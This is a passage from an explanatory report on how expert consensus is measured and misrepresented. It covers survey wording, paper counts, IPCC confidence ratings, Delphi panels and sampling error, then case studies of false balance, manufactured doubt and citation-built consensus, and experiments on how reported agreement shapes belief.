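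The trial also accidentally tested the effect of wording. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78% agreed with the original wording. Six months later, the researchers sent the same list of scientists a new Spanish version, which translates as "Scientific evidence shows us that COVID-19 is caused by a virus", and 142 of the 143 who replied agreed. The researchers suspect that "beyond reasonable doubt" sounded awkward in Spanish. They add that many Argentine scientists have taken courses in the philosophy of science, and that the invitation came from a philosopher, so some may have thought the question was about the nature of proof. Different people may have replied the second time, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but a 21-point jump is bigger than many of the differences of opinion that surveys are meant to measure.

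### Counting papers

Another approach is to count published papers by the position they take. The most famous result, the 97% agreement on human-caused warming that Dellsén cites, comes from a 2013 study by Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues. Volunteers read the abstracts of about 12,000 climate papers from 1991 to 2011 and recorded whether each endorsed the view that humans are causing warming, rejected it, expressed uncertainty or took no position.

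About two-thirds of the abstracts took no position on human-caused warming. Of every 1,000 abstracts, about 333 took a position, and about 323 of these endorsed human-caused warming, six rejected it and three were uncertain. The endorsement rate was therefore 97% among abstracts that took a position and 32% among all abstracts. The claim that "97% of climate papers endorse human-caused warming" is incorrect because it leaves out the papers whose abstracts took no position. The claim that "97% of climate scientists" endorse it is even less accurate, because the study counted papers, and a scientist who wrote 30 of them counts 30 times.

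Critics objected that Cook and colleagues' consensus figure left out the majority of abstracts, which took no position on the cause of global warming. Defenders reply that taking no position is a poor sign of doubt, because authors have little reason to restate what their readers already accept. Few astronomy abstracts mention that the Earth goes round the Sun. Cook and colleagues also asked authors to rate their own full papers. Only about a third of those papers took no position, and 97% of the others agreed that humans are causing global warming.

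Other critics argued that "endorse" was too broad, because it could include abstracts that only implied that humans contribute to warming, without saying how much. Counting only abstracts that explicitly attributed most of the warming to humans, they got less than 1%. That figure is also misleading, because they counted every abstract that gave no estimate as failing to agree. The critics were right, however, that the study shows broad acceptance of a fairly general claim. It is much weaker evidence of how many scientists accept a particular estimate of the human share.

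Critics also objected that the raters had volunteered through a website devoted to rebutting climate scepticism. Scientists' ratings of their own papers partly answer this objection, as do results from other methods. Vickers and colleagues cite both paper counts and a survey of Earth scientists that found agreement of 97% or more. They argue that paper counts have a different weakness, since the exact statement a researcher wants to test may not appear anywhere in the literature. A count also covers years of publications, so it can miss a recent change in scientists' views, such as one prompted by a new trial.

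### Assessments that grade the evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, relies on its report authors' judgment rather than a count of people or papers. Its guidance asks them to assess how good the evidence for a finding is and how far scientists agree on it, and to combine the two into a confidence level from "very low" to "very high". Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, explain that evidence is robust if several independent lines of good research point the same way. Agreement is high if a finding is well established in the field and low if it is speculative or has competing explanations.

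The IPCC also has a scale for how likely something is, on which "virtually certain" means a probability of 99–100%. In one report, it rated an abrupt collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's main circulation in this century "very unlikely", with high confidence. The likelihood rating describes the chance of a collapse, and the confidence rating describes how well scientists understand the circulation. According to earlier interviews that Kause and colleagues cite, some IPCC authors treat the two scales as interchangeable.

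Researchers surveyed IPCC authors about how they used the confidence scale. The authors' confidence rose with both evidence and agreement, but more with evidence. When the evidence was robust but agreement was low, 14% said they would not state a confidence level, compared with 3% when both were high. Eighty-one percent of physical scientists said they always or very frequently followed the guidance, compared with 50% of engineers. Different chapters may therefore have reached the same confidence level in different ways.

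A finding rated "high confidence" is a position that a group has jointly accepted, which is closer than a poll result to what Miller means by a consensus. The rating doesn't show whether 70% or 99% of specialists agree, so a chatbot that turned it into "nearly all scientists agree" would be inventing a number.

Groups that write medical treatment guidelines often use GRADE, which rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are flawed, too small or inconsistent with one another, and they can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large. If the only evidence on breakfast came from surveys of what people remember eating, reviewers using GRADE would probably rate it low even if all 100 researchers accepted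 the claim. This rating suits the weight-of-evidence standard better than it suits a report of opinion, although experts still use their judgement to assign it.

Where the evidence is thin, medical researchers often use the Delphi method, in which experts vote anonymously on a set of statements over several rounds. Delphi panels measure the percentage of experts who agree with each statement, but the threshold for consensus varies between panels. In fertility medicine, *Effect of Genetic Variants of Gonadotropins and Their Receptors* required more than 66% of the votes. Nine of the 25 people who completed its survey had sat on the board that revised and approved the statements before the vote.

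*Diagnosis, Treatment and Long-Term Management of Vitamin B12 Deficiency in Adults* declared consensus if the 95% confidence interval around the share of panelists who agreed, meaning the range that allows for chance in who took part, did not fall below 50%. A panel of 40 needs about 65% agreement to meet that standard, but a panel of 400 needs only about 55%. A large panel can therefore reach consensus with a vote that most readers would call divided.

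Specialists don't seem to agree on the best method for gathering expert opinion. For the review *Expert opinion in decision-making*, researchers invited 80 methodologists to rank six methods by rigour. Only 11 completed the survey, and their agreement scored 0.04 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

### Which experts to count

In the invented breakfast example, adding family doctors to the panel raised support from 60% to 80%. Karger and colleagues provide a real example. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and academic partners, they put the same questions about AI and the US economy to economists, AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), and members of the public. Respondents forecast economic growth for the periods ending in 2030 and 2050, first based on their own view of how AI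 would develop and then assuming that AI progressed rapidly and surpassed humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth.

| Group | People | 2045–49, own view of AI | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 52 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
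| Public | 401 | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The researchers conclude that the groups differed little compared with the disagreement within each group. This is true of the near-term forecasts. If AI progresses rapidly, the groups' median growth forecasts for 2025–29 range from 3.3% to 3.7%, while the middle half of the economists' forecasts ranges from 2.9% to 4.5%. The long-term gap is harder to dismiss. The economists' median is 3.5% a year, which would double the economy in about 20 years, and the AI specialists' is 5.3%, which would double it in about 13. The study's summary says that "experts" expect long-term growth of around 4% with rapid AI progress, which is half a point above the economists' median and more than a point below the AI specialists'.

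It isn't obvious which group to quote. Economists know more about how economies absorb new technology, and AI specialists know more about the technology itself, though many work for companies that sell it. Superforecasters may know less about either subject, but they have a track record, which Goldman thought was perhaps the best evidence of expertise. Once the forecasts can be checked against what happened, the results should show whose predictions to trust more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a public summary of the study. Until then, a chatbot would do better to give the groups' answers separately than to average them.

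The choice of experts matters much less for some questions. In the Covid survey, 93.5% of physicists agreed with the statement, almost the same share as among all scientists. Vickers and colleagues defend asking scientists broadly, partly because a small circle of specialists can become an echo chamber and partly because people have used the label "true expert" to exclude important voices. They accept that some questions call for a narrower group. The cause of Covid was so widely known by 2023 that a physicist could answer almost as well as a virologist, but few physicists could say whether skipping breakfast makes people gain weight.

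The AI study also measured how unsure each expert was, which a simple poll leaves out. Besides a best guess, respondents gave a low figure that they thought growth had only a 10% chance of falling below and a high figure that they thought it had only a 10% chance of exceeding. The economists' best guesses for growth in 2025–29 were fairly close together, with half between 2.0% and 3.0%, but the typical economist's own range ran from 1.0% to 4.0%. Karger and colleagues attributed about 84% of the total variation in these forecasts to the economists' own uncertainty and only about 16% to disagreement between them. A chatbot that reported only the best guesses would make economists sound much surer than they were.

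### Sampling error, missing replies and old polls

If a panel is a random sample of a larger profession, chance affects who ends up on it. For a share p among n randomly chosen experts, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 40 panel members and a share of 60%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 40), or about 15 percentage points. The true share in the profession could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%, so the result doesn't establish that a majority agrees. With 100 members the margin is about 10 points, and halving that would take 400 members. On panels of this size, the two-point gap between supporters and opponents in the minimum wage poll is too small to show which side is larger in the profession.

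The Clark Center chooses its panel members rather than sampling economists at random, so the formula is only a rough guide to what other economists think. It doesn't apply to the panel's own views, because if all 40 members answer, "24 of the 40 agreed" has no sampling error. A chatbot therefore has much stronger evidence for saying "60% of the panel agreed" than "60% of economists agreed".

With 6,807 replies, the Covid survey has a margin of error of only 0.6 points. That margin doesn't account for the 13,278 scientists who didn't reply, and there are signs that they differed from those who did. Agreement was 95.2% among the first 4,505 respondents but only about 89% among the remaining 2,302, which brought the overall figure down to 93.2%. If the scientists who never replied were like the late respondents, agreement among everyone invited would be about 91%. That is still strong agreement,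 but the difference is several times the margin of error. In a later survey of astrobiologists that used the same method, agreement fell from 89.7% after two days to 86.5% at the close.

Longer surveys lose far more people. The AI study took respondents eight hours on average, and of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted, 147 completed it, or 3%. The researchers kept the 121 who met their criteria. The economists who took part were younger and more European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Giving more weight to underrepresented regions and levels of experience changed the results little. But weighting can only correct for recorded traits, so it would not correct the results if economists who find AI exciting were more willing to spend a working day on the survey.

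Opinions also change after a poll closes. The $9 minimum wage poll dates from 2013, and a chatbot that quoted it today without the year would present old views about an old proposal as current. Opinions about AI may change within a few months. The AI study ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and a separate panel that answered in February 2026 already thought rapid progress more likely, although its economic forecasts were much the same.

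Comparing an old poll with a new one shows how opinion has changed only if both sets of respondents are the same kind of people. The first PhilPapers survey, in 2009, covered 99 departments in a handful of regions, while the 2020 survey included philosophers around the world who publish in English. The organisers therefore selected 2,407 philosophers from departments comparable to the original ones and used only their answers to measure how views had changed.

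## False balance, manufactured doubt and manufactured consensus in documented cases

Most of what people know about expert opinion comes from newspapers, broadcasters, journals and official bodies, any of which can give a wrong impression of how far experts agree. Researchers have studied several such cases closely enough to show how the wrong impression arose and what an outsider could have noticed at the time.

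### Climate change in the newspapers

The best-known study of false balance, *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), examined coverage of global warming in four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002: the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times. The researchers found 3,543 news stories, excluding opinion pieces and letters, and read about every sixth one, 636 in all. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. Fifty-three percent of the 340 gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the view that natural fluctuations could explain all of it. Another 35% mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, which the researchers considered closest to the scientific position. The rest split almost evenly between stories that stressed doubt and stories that mentioned only human causes.

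Coverage in 1988 and 1989 did not differ significantly from the scientific position, but it did in every year from 1990. By then a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople had become prominent, and government officials had overtaken scientists as the most-cited sources. Boykoff and Boykoff also point out, as Dunwoody and a colleague did in 1992, that the typical journalist has neither the time nor the expertise to check a scientific claim and quotes both sides instead.

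One weakness of the study is that it compares every year's stories with much the same scientific consensus. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC wrote that the warming observed so far could be largely due to natural variability, and that scientists were unlikely to detect the human effect unequivocally for a decade or more. Its second report described a "discernible" human influence, but the IPCC did not attribute most of the previous 50 years' warming to greenhouse gases until 2001. A story that gave equal space to human and natural explanations of past warming was therefore more accurate in 1990 than in 2001, so the charge of false balance is strongest for the later years.

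The study also reports that 78% of 367 stories gave balanced coverage to what governments should do, from voluntary steps to mandatory cuts. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a blog post that accepts the findings about the science, rightly objects that this confuses what scientists know with what ought to be done. Climate scientists can say how a given cut in emissions would affect temperatures, but whether the cut is worth the cost is partly a question of values, so balancing views on that question is not false balance.

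A careful reader could sometimes have recognized false balance in stories about the causes of warming. In 1995 the Washington Post set the fears of the president of the Maldives, a country threatened by rising seas, against the view of an astrophysicist at a London weather-forecasting firm. The astrophysicist predicted that by 2000 the theory of man-made warming would look like the scientific gaffe of the century. The article named him and his employer, so a reader could ask why one forecaster counted for as much as the IPCC's published reports, but it did not show how many climate scientists agreed with him.

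### How far the pattern has faded

The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, had a similar problem. Its governing body at the time, the BBC Trust, commissioned the geneticist Steve Jones to assess its science coverage and published the result as *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011). Researchers worked through some 9,000 items of news and factual programming for the review, according to Imperial College London's *BBC science coverage* (2011). According to the Science Media Centre's *Review challenges BBC on science coverage*, the review found that the coverage was generally good but drew on a narrow range of outside sources and sometimes put the appearance of impartiality before accuracy. Jones described an "over-rigid" use of the impartiality guidelines that gave "undue attention to marginal opinion", for example on the existence of man-made climate change,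 according to the Trust's follow-up report as quoted by the blog North Coast Voices (2014).

Jones and the BBC later disagreed about whether anything had changed. Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of due weight in the BBC's coverage* reports that the BBC appointed a science editor, set up a forum to oversee science coverage and trained its editors. In March 2014, Jones accused BBC News of ignoring his findings and repeating the same mistakes (Ponsford, 2014, *BBC News sticking two fingers up to management*).

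*Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021), whose authors include one of the two Boykoffs, examined 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Two people independently classified each article. Of the 2,662 that took a position on the causes of climate change, 90% matched the scientific consensus, 6% gave false balance and 4% denied or played down the human role. The researchers conclude that it is time to stop claiming that balanced coverage of the cause still dominates.

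The average hides large differences between newspapers. These are the two most accurate newspapers in the study by McAllister and colleagues, the three least accurate, and the New York Times for comparison.

| Newspaper | Relevant articles | Matched the consensus | False balance | Denied or played down the human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto Star | 152 | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Guardian and Observer (UK) | 520 | 95.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% |
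| New York Times | 274 | 91.2% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| Daily Mail and Mail on Sunday (UK) | 80 | 72.5% | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| Daily and Sunday Telegraph (Australia) | 52 | 71.2% | 15.4% | 13.5% |
| National Post (Canada) | 120 | 70.8% | 9.2% | 20.0% |

The three least accurate newspapers lean to the right. In the Daily Mail and the National Post, articles that dismissed the human role in climate change outnumbered falsely balanced ones about two to one, so the main problem in those two papers was one-sidedness. Accuracy was lowest in 2010, at 82%, after hackers released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and highest in 2015, at 96%.

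The drop from 53% to 6% somewhat exaggerates the improvement. The later study included letters and opinion pieces, left out the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal, and counted an article as accurate if it simply took human-caused warming for granted, as one report on a senator's planned emissions bill did. Still, these differences seem too small to explain most of the drop. Both studies covered the New York Times and the Washington Post, and after 2005 false balance appeared in only 7% and 4% of their articles, respectively.

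Bohr (2020), in *Reporting on climate change*, warns that the national "prestige press" may not represent newspapers in general and that false balance may have moved elsewhere. Researchers at the University of California, Merced, found that prominent climate contrarians received 49% more media coverage than climate scientists (Desdemona Despair, *Media coverage creates false balance on climate science*, 2019). The gap shrank to about 1% when the researchers counted only mainstream outlets.

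### Agreement that the news leaves out

*Are Experts (News)Worthy?* (Merkley, 2020) looked beyond climate change to ten issues on which scientists or economists largely agree. Merkley analysed over 280,000 news stories by computer, with people reading samples. False balance was infrequent. Most stories emphasised arguments in line with the experts' view, and few quoted contrarian experts. The bigger problem was that stories rarely conveyed what experts thought, and even more rarely mentioned that they agreed.

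Merkley's sources included six newspapers, six television networks and the Associated Press, going back to 1980, according to The Journalist's Resource. Republican-leaning outlets cited experts less than Democratic-leaning ones on issues where Republican politicians resist the consensus, and the reverse held where Democratic politicians resist it. *When experts talk, does anyone listen?* (2019), the dissertation behind the paper, adds that stories discussing expert agreement usually surrounded it with politicians' claims and counterclaims.

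Someone could therefore follow the news on trade or nuclear power for years and know the politicians' positions well without learning that specialists mostly agreed. Nothing would alert them, because a story that omits expert opinion looks complete. Merkley studied only issues with broad expert agreement, so his results don't show how journalists handle questions on which experts are split, such as the $9 minimum wage.

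### Doubt as a product

The tobacco industry manufactured doubt on purpose, whereas journalists produced false balance mostly by habit. Much of the evidence comes from the industry's own files, which lawsuits made public in the 1990s. In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 US newspapers. They claimed in it that there was "no agreement among the authorities" about the cause of lung cancer, and they promised to pay for more research.

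In 1954 some respected statisticians still doubted that smoking caused cancer, so the claim that experts disagreed was not entirely false. It became much harder to defend after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Yet in 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo, "Doubt is our product", and described doubt as the best way of competing with the facts in the public's mind.

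In *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe a "Tobacco Strategy" that relied on scientists willing to cast doubt on other scientists' results, with guidance from industry lawyers and public relations experts (quoted in the LitCharts study guide to the book). They argue that the same strategy was used against the evidence on second-hand smoke, asbestos, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. Two physicists, Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer, were prominent in several of these disputes, which an outsider could notice. A specialist may well dissent in his own field, but someone who rejects the consensus in oncology, atmospheric chemistry and climate science is unlikely to be an active researcher in all three.

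The tobacco companies signed the 1954 statement, so any reader could see who was denying that scientists agreed. The industry's influence was harder to see in the research grants and consultancies that followed, because the scientists who received them had real credentials and often did sound work on other causes of disease.

A survey of experts would not necessarily have solved the problem. In a poll that the American Cancer Society organised in 1960, only about a third of US doctors considered smoking a major cause of lung cancer, and more than two-fifths of the doctors smoked. Smokers who read an accurate report of that poll would have learned that most doctors were unconvinced. We can't tell from the poll how much of this doubt the industry caused, and some came from doctors' own habits and honest caution. But researchers who had studied smoking and cancer were better judges of this question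 than doctors in general, whom the industry's advertising could reach more easily.

Industry groups later planned something similar for climate change. In 1998 the press obtained a draft plan by an informal group that met at the American Petroleum Institute in Washington and drew its members from oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy organisations. According to Boykoff and Boykoff, the plan proposed recruiting scientists who shared the industry's views, training them in public relations and spending $600,000 on reaching journalists. The group would measure its success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science, which is close to what Boykoff and Boykoff later counted. The leaked draft doesn't prove that anyone carried out the plan in full, and newspapers had started to balance their stories eight years earlier.

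Shapiro (2014), in *Special Interests and the Media*, models a journalist who reports expert opinion to a voter while interest groups pay to acquire advocates with credentials. Such advocates are easier to find when experts are divided, so their appearance can be evidence of a division even though an interest group recruited them. Suppose an industry has a 90% chance of finding three credentialed critics if a field is split and a 30% chance if the field is nearly unanimous. Seeing three critics on television then triples the odds that the field is split. But if billions of dollars are at stake, the industry may keep paying until it finds three critics in either case, and their appearance is then no evidence of a split. Shapiro's model also predicts that competition between interest groups can leave voters less informed, especially where the economic stakes are large and a scientific consensus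 is likely.

### A consensus built from citations

Agreement can also look much stronger than the evidence behind it even when no industry or campaign is promoting it. Inclusion body myositis is a muscle-wasting disease. Many papers stated that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the muscles. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, collected every English-language paper on this claim in PubMed, the main index of medical research, and mapped the citations among them. The 242 papers and 675 citations formed more than 220,000 chains of references supporting the claim.

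Almost all of those chains led back to a handful of experiments. Four of the most authoritative papers came from the same laboratory, and two of them used the same data without citing each other, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog on academic publishing. Greenberg identified three ways in which the claim had gained authority it had not earned:

- Citation bias: researchers mostly ignored papers whose data weakened or contradicted the claim. The supportive experiments received about 94% of the citations to original data.
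- Amplification: more and more papers repeated the claim without adding data about it.
- Invention: among other things, researchers turned a hypothesis into a fact merely by citing it as one.

Greenberg found the same distortions in grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, where scientists sometimes used them to justify funding. The apparent agreement could therefore help pay for research that would extend it.

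A count of papers like the one Cook and colleagues made for climate change would probably have found near-unanimous support here. Goldman asks whether the second of two agreeing experts had any chance of catching the first one's mistakes. By that standard the support was much weaker, since most of the papers had added no data of their own. Nothing would have looked wrong in any single paper, and an outsider could have found the problem only by following references back until they reached an experiment. Greenberg needed a map of the whole literature to see its extent.

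Greenberg's analysis shows that the claim had weaker support than its citations suggested, but does not show that the claim is false. He examined one claim in one small field, and a specialist in a disease is likely to pick a claim he already doubts. His study is therefore better evidence of how the process works than of how common it is.

### Two camps on salt

Citations in research on dietary salt form two clusters. Ludovic Trinquart and two colleagues gathered 269 scientific reports and comments, published between 1979 and 2014, on whether cutting salt across a population improves health. Of these, 54% supported the idea, 33% did not and 13% were inconclusive, according to Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Science on Salt Is Polarized, Study Finds*. Writers on both sides were 50% more likely to cite reports that reached conclusions similar to their own, according to Columbia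 Magazine's *The Great Salt Debate that Wasn't*.

Even the systematic reviews, which are supposed to collect all the relevant evidence, differed in which studies they included. If one review included a study, the chance that another would include it was less than one in three. *How Scientists Fail To Impact Controversies in Epidemiology*, in The Epidemiology Monitor, quotes Trinquart and his colleagues' complaint that scientists were "not engaged in a collaborative effort to arrive at a data-informed consensus".

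Someone who started from one paper and followed its references would mostly have found support for that paper's view, and might have concluded that experts agreed. Here the check was easy, because a layperson can compare reference lists without understanding the statistics. Two reviews with opposite conclusions and largely different reference lists are a sign that neither gives the whole picture.

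How evenly experts are divided is still disputed. The 54% and 33% are shares of publications, and a few prolific critics could account for many of them. Neal (2016), replying to the study, argued that the evidence strongly favours salt reduction, which almost every government and learned society with a position recommends. He declared that he chaired the Australian division of World Action on Salt and Health, a campaign group. That interest is more a reason to check his claim about official bodies, which anyone can do, than to dismiss it. *Mapping the Cognitive Architecture of Health Beliefs* cites a review that attributes claims of harm from low salt to faulty methods and commercial interests. These sources are better summarised as "most health bodies recommend cutting salt, but researchers disagree about the benefits for whole populations, especially at low intakes" than as "experts agree"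 or "experts are split".

### The Lancet statement on the origin of Covid-19

On 19 February 2020, weeks after the new coronavirus became known, the medical journal The Lancet published a statement in which 27 public health scientists condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin" and said that scientists from several countries "overwhelmingly conclude" that the virus came from wildlife. The signatories declared no competing interests.

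In November 2020 the campaign group US Right to Know released emails, obtained through public records requests, showing that Peter Daszak had drafted the statement and did not want it to be identifiable as coming from one organisation or person. Daszak was president of the EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation that had passed US government grant money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory at the centre of suspicions about a leak. In June 2021 The Lancet published an addendum with a much fuller disclosure from him.

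Readers could see part of this from the start. The statement listed the signatories' affiliations, several of them with EcoHealth, and the organisation's work with the Wuhan laboratory was public. Readers could also have asked how 27 people who had chosen to sign knew what scientists "overwhelmingly" thought, since nobody had surveyed scientists. But they could not have known who wrote the first draft, or that Kristian Andersen, a virologist who publicly argued in March 2020 that a laboratory origin was implausible, had told a senior US official in January that some features of the virus might look engineered. His email became public in 2021. Andersen has explained that further evidence changed his mind, which is normal in science, but at the time the public saw only his conclusion.

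The undisclosed interest doesn't show that the signatories were wrong. In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, 168 experts put the chance of a natural origin at 77% on average and the chance of a research-related accident at 21%. On these figures, the statement had the majority view right but greatly overstated its certainty, although a 2024 survey can't show what experts thought in February 2020. The origin remains disputed. Intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence, and international investigators have not received all the data they requested from China.

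### The slow acceptance of airborne spread

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media, as a "fact", that Covid-19 was not airborne. It held that the virus spread mainly through droplets that soon fall to the ground, and through touch. This affected the precautions people took, because hand-washing and keeping a metre apart work well against falling droplets but much less well against particles that linger in a closed room.

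In July 2020 Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton, who study airborne particles and infection, published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, for health authorities to recognise airborne spread of COVID-19. The WHO then accepted that it could not rule out such spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It added inhalation to its public advice in spring 2021 but did not use the word "airborne" there until December.

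Part of the disagreement was about the word "airborne". Many infection-control doctors reserved it for diseases such as measles, which can infect people across a building, while aerosol physicists used it for any virus that people inhale from the air. As evidence, the doctors looked for outbreaks that only long-range spread could explain, whereas the aerosol scientists thought the physics of breathing and talking already made inhalation likely. A single poll of both groups would have hidden these differences.

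From July, anyone could see that a substantial group of specialists rejected the official position. Earlier clues were weaker. The WHO had made a categorical claim about a virus that scientists had known for only three months, and in May US health officials reported that 53 of the 61 people at a choir rehearsal in Washington state had fallen ill. A layperson might have wondered how droplets and touch alone could infect so many singers in one evening, but could not have known how many scientists shared that doubt. It is still uncertain how much of the virus's spread happens at long range. In 2024 the WHO proposed terminology that no longer sharply divides droplets from aerosols.

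## Experiments on how reported agreement changes what people believe

The tobacco and climate cases show how the public can get a wrong impression of expert opinion, but not how much any one report contributes to it. To measure that, researchers randomly assign people to see different reports and compare the groups' answers. They usually express the result as an effect size, the difference between the groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.1 puts the average reader of a report above about 54% of the people who didn't see it, and 0.5 puts that reader above about 69%.

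### One comment from each side

False balance should do the least harm to readers who can see exactly how many experts are on each side. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether it still harms them.

His first three experiments used film reviews. In each, 195 to 301 Americans, recruited online, saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated the film's overall score out of 100. Critics had widely praised five of the films and were divided over the other five. Some participants saw only the counts, while others also saw labelled excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews. People who saw the excerpts distinguished less sharply between the two kinds of film, with effect sizes of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59. The changes were small in points.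 People who saw only the counts put the praised films roughly 35 points above the others, and the excerpts narrowed that gap by about one point in the first experiment, less than half a point in the second and nearly five in the third. Only the third experiment made people rate each excerpt first, so excerpts may distort estimates more when readers pay attention to them, as they probably do in a news story.

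Koehler then ran the experiment with economists' opinions from the Clark Center's panel. Each of 393 participants saw the panel's percentages on one of four statements. The economists had largely agreed that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules (93% agreed and 2% disagreed) and that taxis should be able to charge more at busy times (86% and 4%). They had split on the other two statements, about automation and the minimum wage. Half of the participants also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed.

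The comments noticeably reduced how much agreement people saw among the economists on the carbon tax and taxi fares, but made little difference on the two divided issues. People who had read the comments were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough on the first two issues to guide government policy. It didn't matter whether the percentages came before or after the comments.

The comments did not affect Koehler's three measures of perceived agreement equally. The clearest effect was on a general rating from "very little agreement" to "a lot". The effect was weaker when he asked for the chance that two randomly chosen panel members would share an opinion, which is about 87% for the carbon tax and 35% for the minimum wage. When he asked how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. People could answer that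 last question almost directly from the percentages, so the comments may have changed their impression of the dispute more than their understanding of the numbers.

Koehler offers four possible explanations, none of which he tested directly:

- Readers may not discount a comment enough for the way somebody chose it. In an older experiment, people who watched an interview with a cruel prison guard thought worse of prison guards in general, even if they knew that the interviewers had picked him because he was unusual.
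- Two opposing comments may make readers think of two camps, which pulls their estimates towards an even split.
- The experience of conflict may make readers less confident about everything to do with the issue, and so less willing to give a high or low rating.
- The comments may cancel out and become useless information, which is known to weaken the effect of useful information alongside it.

He thinks the last is the least likely, because two typical reviews that did not conflict did not blur the film estimates as the opposing ones did. That evidence is weak, since people who saw typical reviews gave estimates that fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ reliably from either.

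Another possibility is that readers drew reasonable conclusions from the comments. The economist who disagreed about the carbon tax wrote that no sufficient tax was feasible worldwide, which does not contradict the statement that such a tax would be cheaper. The one who disagreed about taxi fares called the policy "probably a good policy" but pointed out that some people would lose. Readers may have concluded that the experts were less divided on the facts, or more divided on the policy, than the percentages suggested. An experiment that uses the percentages as the only correct answer will count that conclusion as an error, even though comments can give readers information that percentages leave out.

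These results complicate the advice to give readers both the numbers and each side's reasons. On breakfast and weight, where the invented panel split 60, 25 and 15, one reason from each side would probably do little harm. On a carbon tax, a chatbot that quoted supporters and opponents in proportion would need about 46 supporting comments for every opposing one. It would do better to give the percentages and explain the few dissenters' objections, without pairing a supporting economist with an opposing one.

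### Whether a statement of expert opinion repairs the damage

Koehler's participants had no strong views on unnamed films and few on taxi fares. Many people do have strong views on climate change. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) found that news coverage giving contrarians and climate scientists equal voice lowered readers' estimates of scientific agreement on climate change, and lowered them more among people who strongly favour free markets.

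Imundo (2021), working with the psychologist David Rapp, ran three experiments on climate change testing whether a weight-of-evidence statement, a sentence or two about where most experts stand, could undo this effect. Contrarian views reduced perceived agreement whether people read them alone or next to the mainstream view, and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. People who then read a weight-of-evidence statement showed no such reduction, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the scientific view. *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*, a summary from Rapp's own university, Northwestern, quotes the researchers' conclusion that such statements may let journalists include fringe voices without making settled ideas look controversial.

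This seems to contradict Koehler, whose readers were still misled despite having a better weight-of-evidence statement than most newspapers could print. The results probably differ because the studies made different comparisons. Imundo tested whether contrarian views plus a statement left people worse informed than they would otherwise have been. Most people start out underestimating agreement on climate change, so the statement had a lot to correct. Koehler compared the numbers plus the comments with the numbers alone. Both results can be true because stating the spread of expert opinion helps, and adding a matched pair of opposing experts reduces that benefit.

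The form of the statement also matters. Koehler cites work by Dixon and colleagues on the discredited link between vaccines and autism, in which adding a photograph of one or more scientists from the majority made figures for expert opinion better at offsetting false balance. The photograph adds no evidence, but it helps readers picture the majority as people, as a quotation already does for the dissenter. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, which reports two experiments on climate change, found that people who read a numerical statement of agreement estimated higher agreement than people who read a statement in words. That supports the advice to reporters to give numbers, at least when the numbers are high.

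### Telling people that experts agree

In 2013, according to the same paper, only 42% of American adults believed that most scientists think global warming is happening, and only 22% put agreement among climate scientists above 80%. Some psychologists concluded that correcting this mistake might also change people's own beliefs and their support for public action. In their gateway belief model, a message that scientists agree raises a person's estimate of the agreement, which strengthens the person's own beliefs about climate change, which in turn increases support for public action. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015) tested the model by experiment, because most earlier evidence came from surveys, which showed only that people who perceive more agreement also hold stronger beliefs about climate change.

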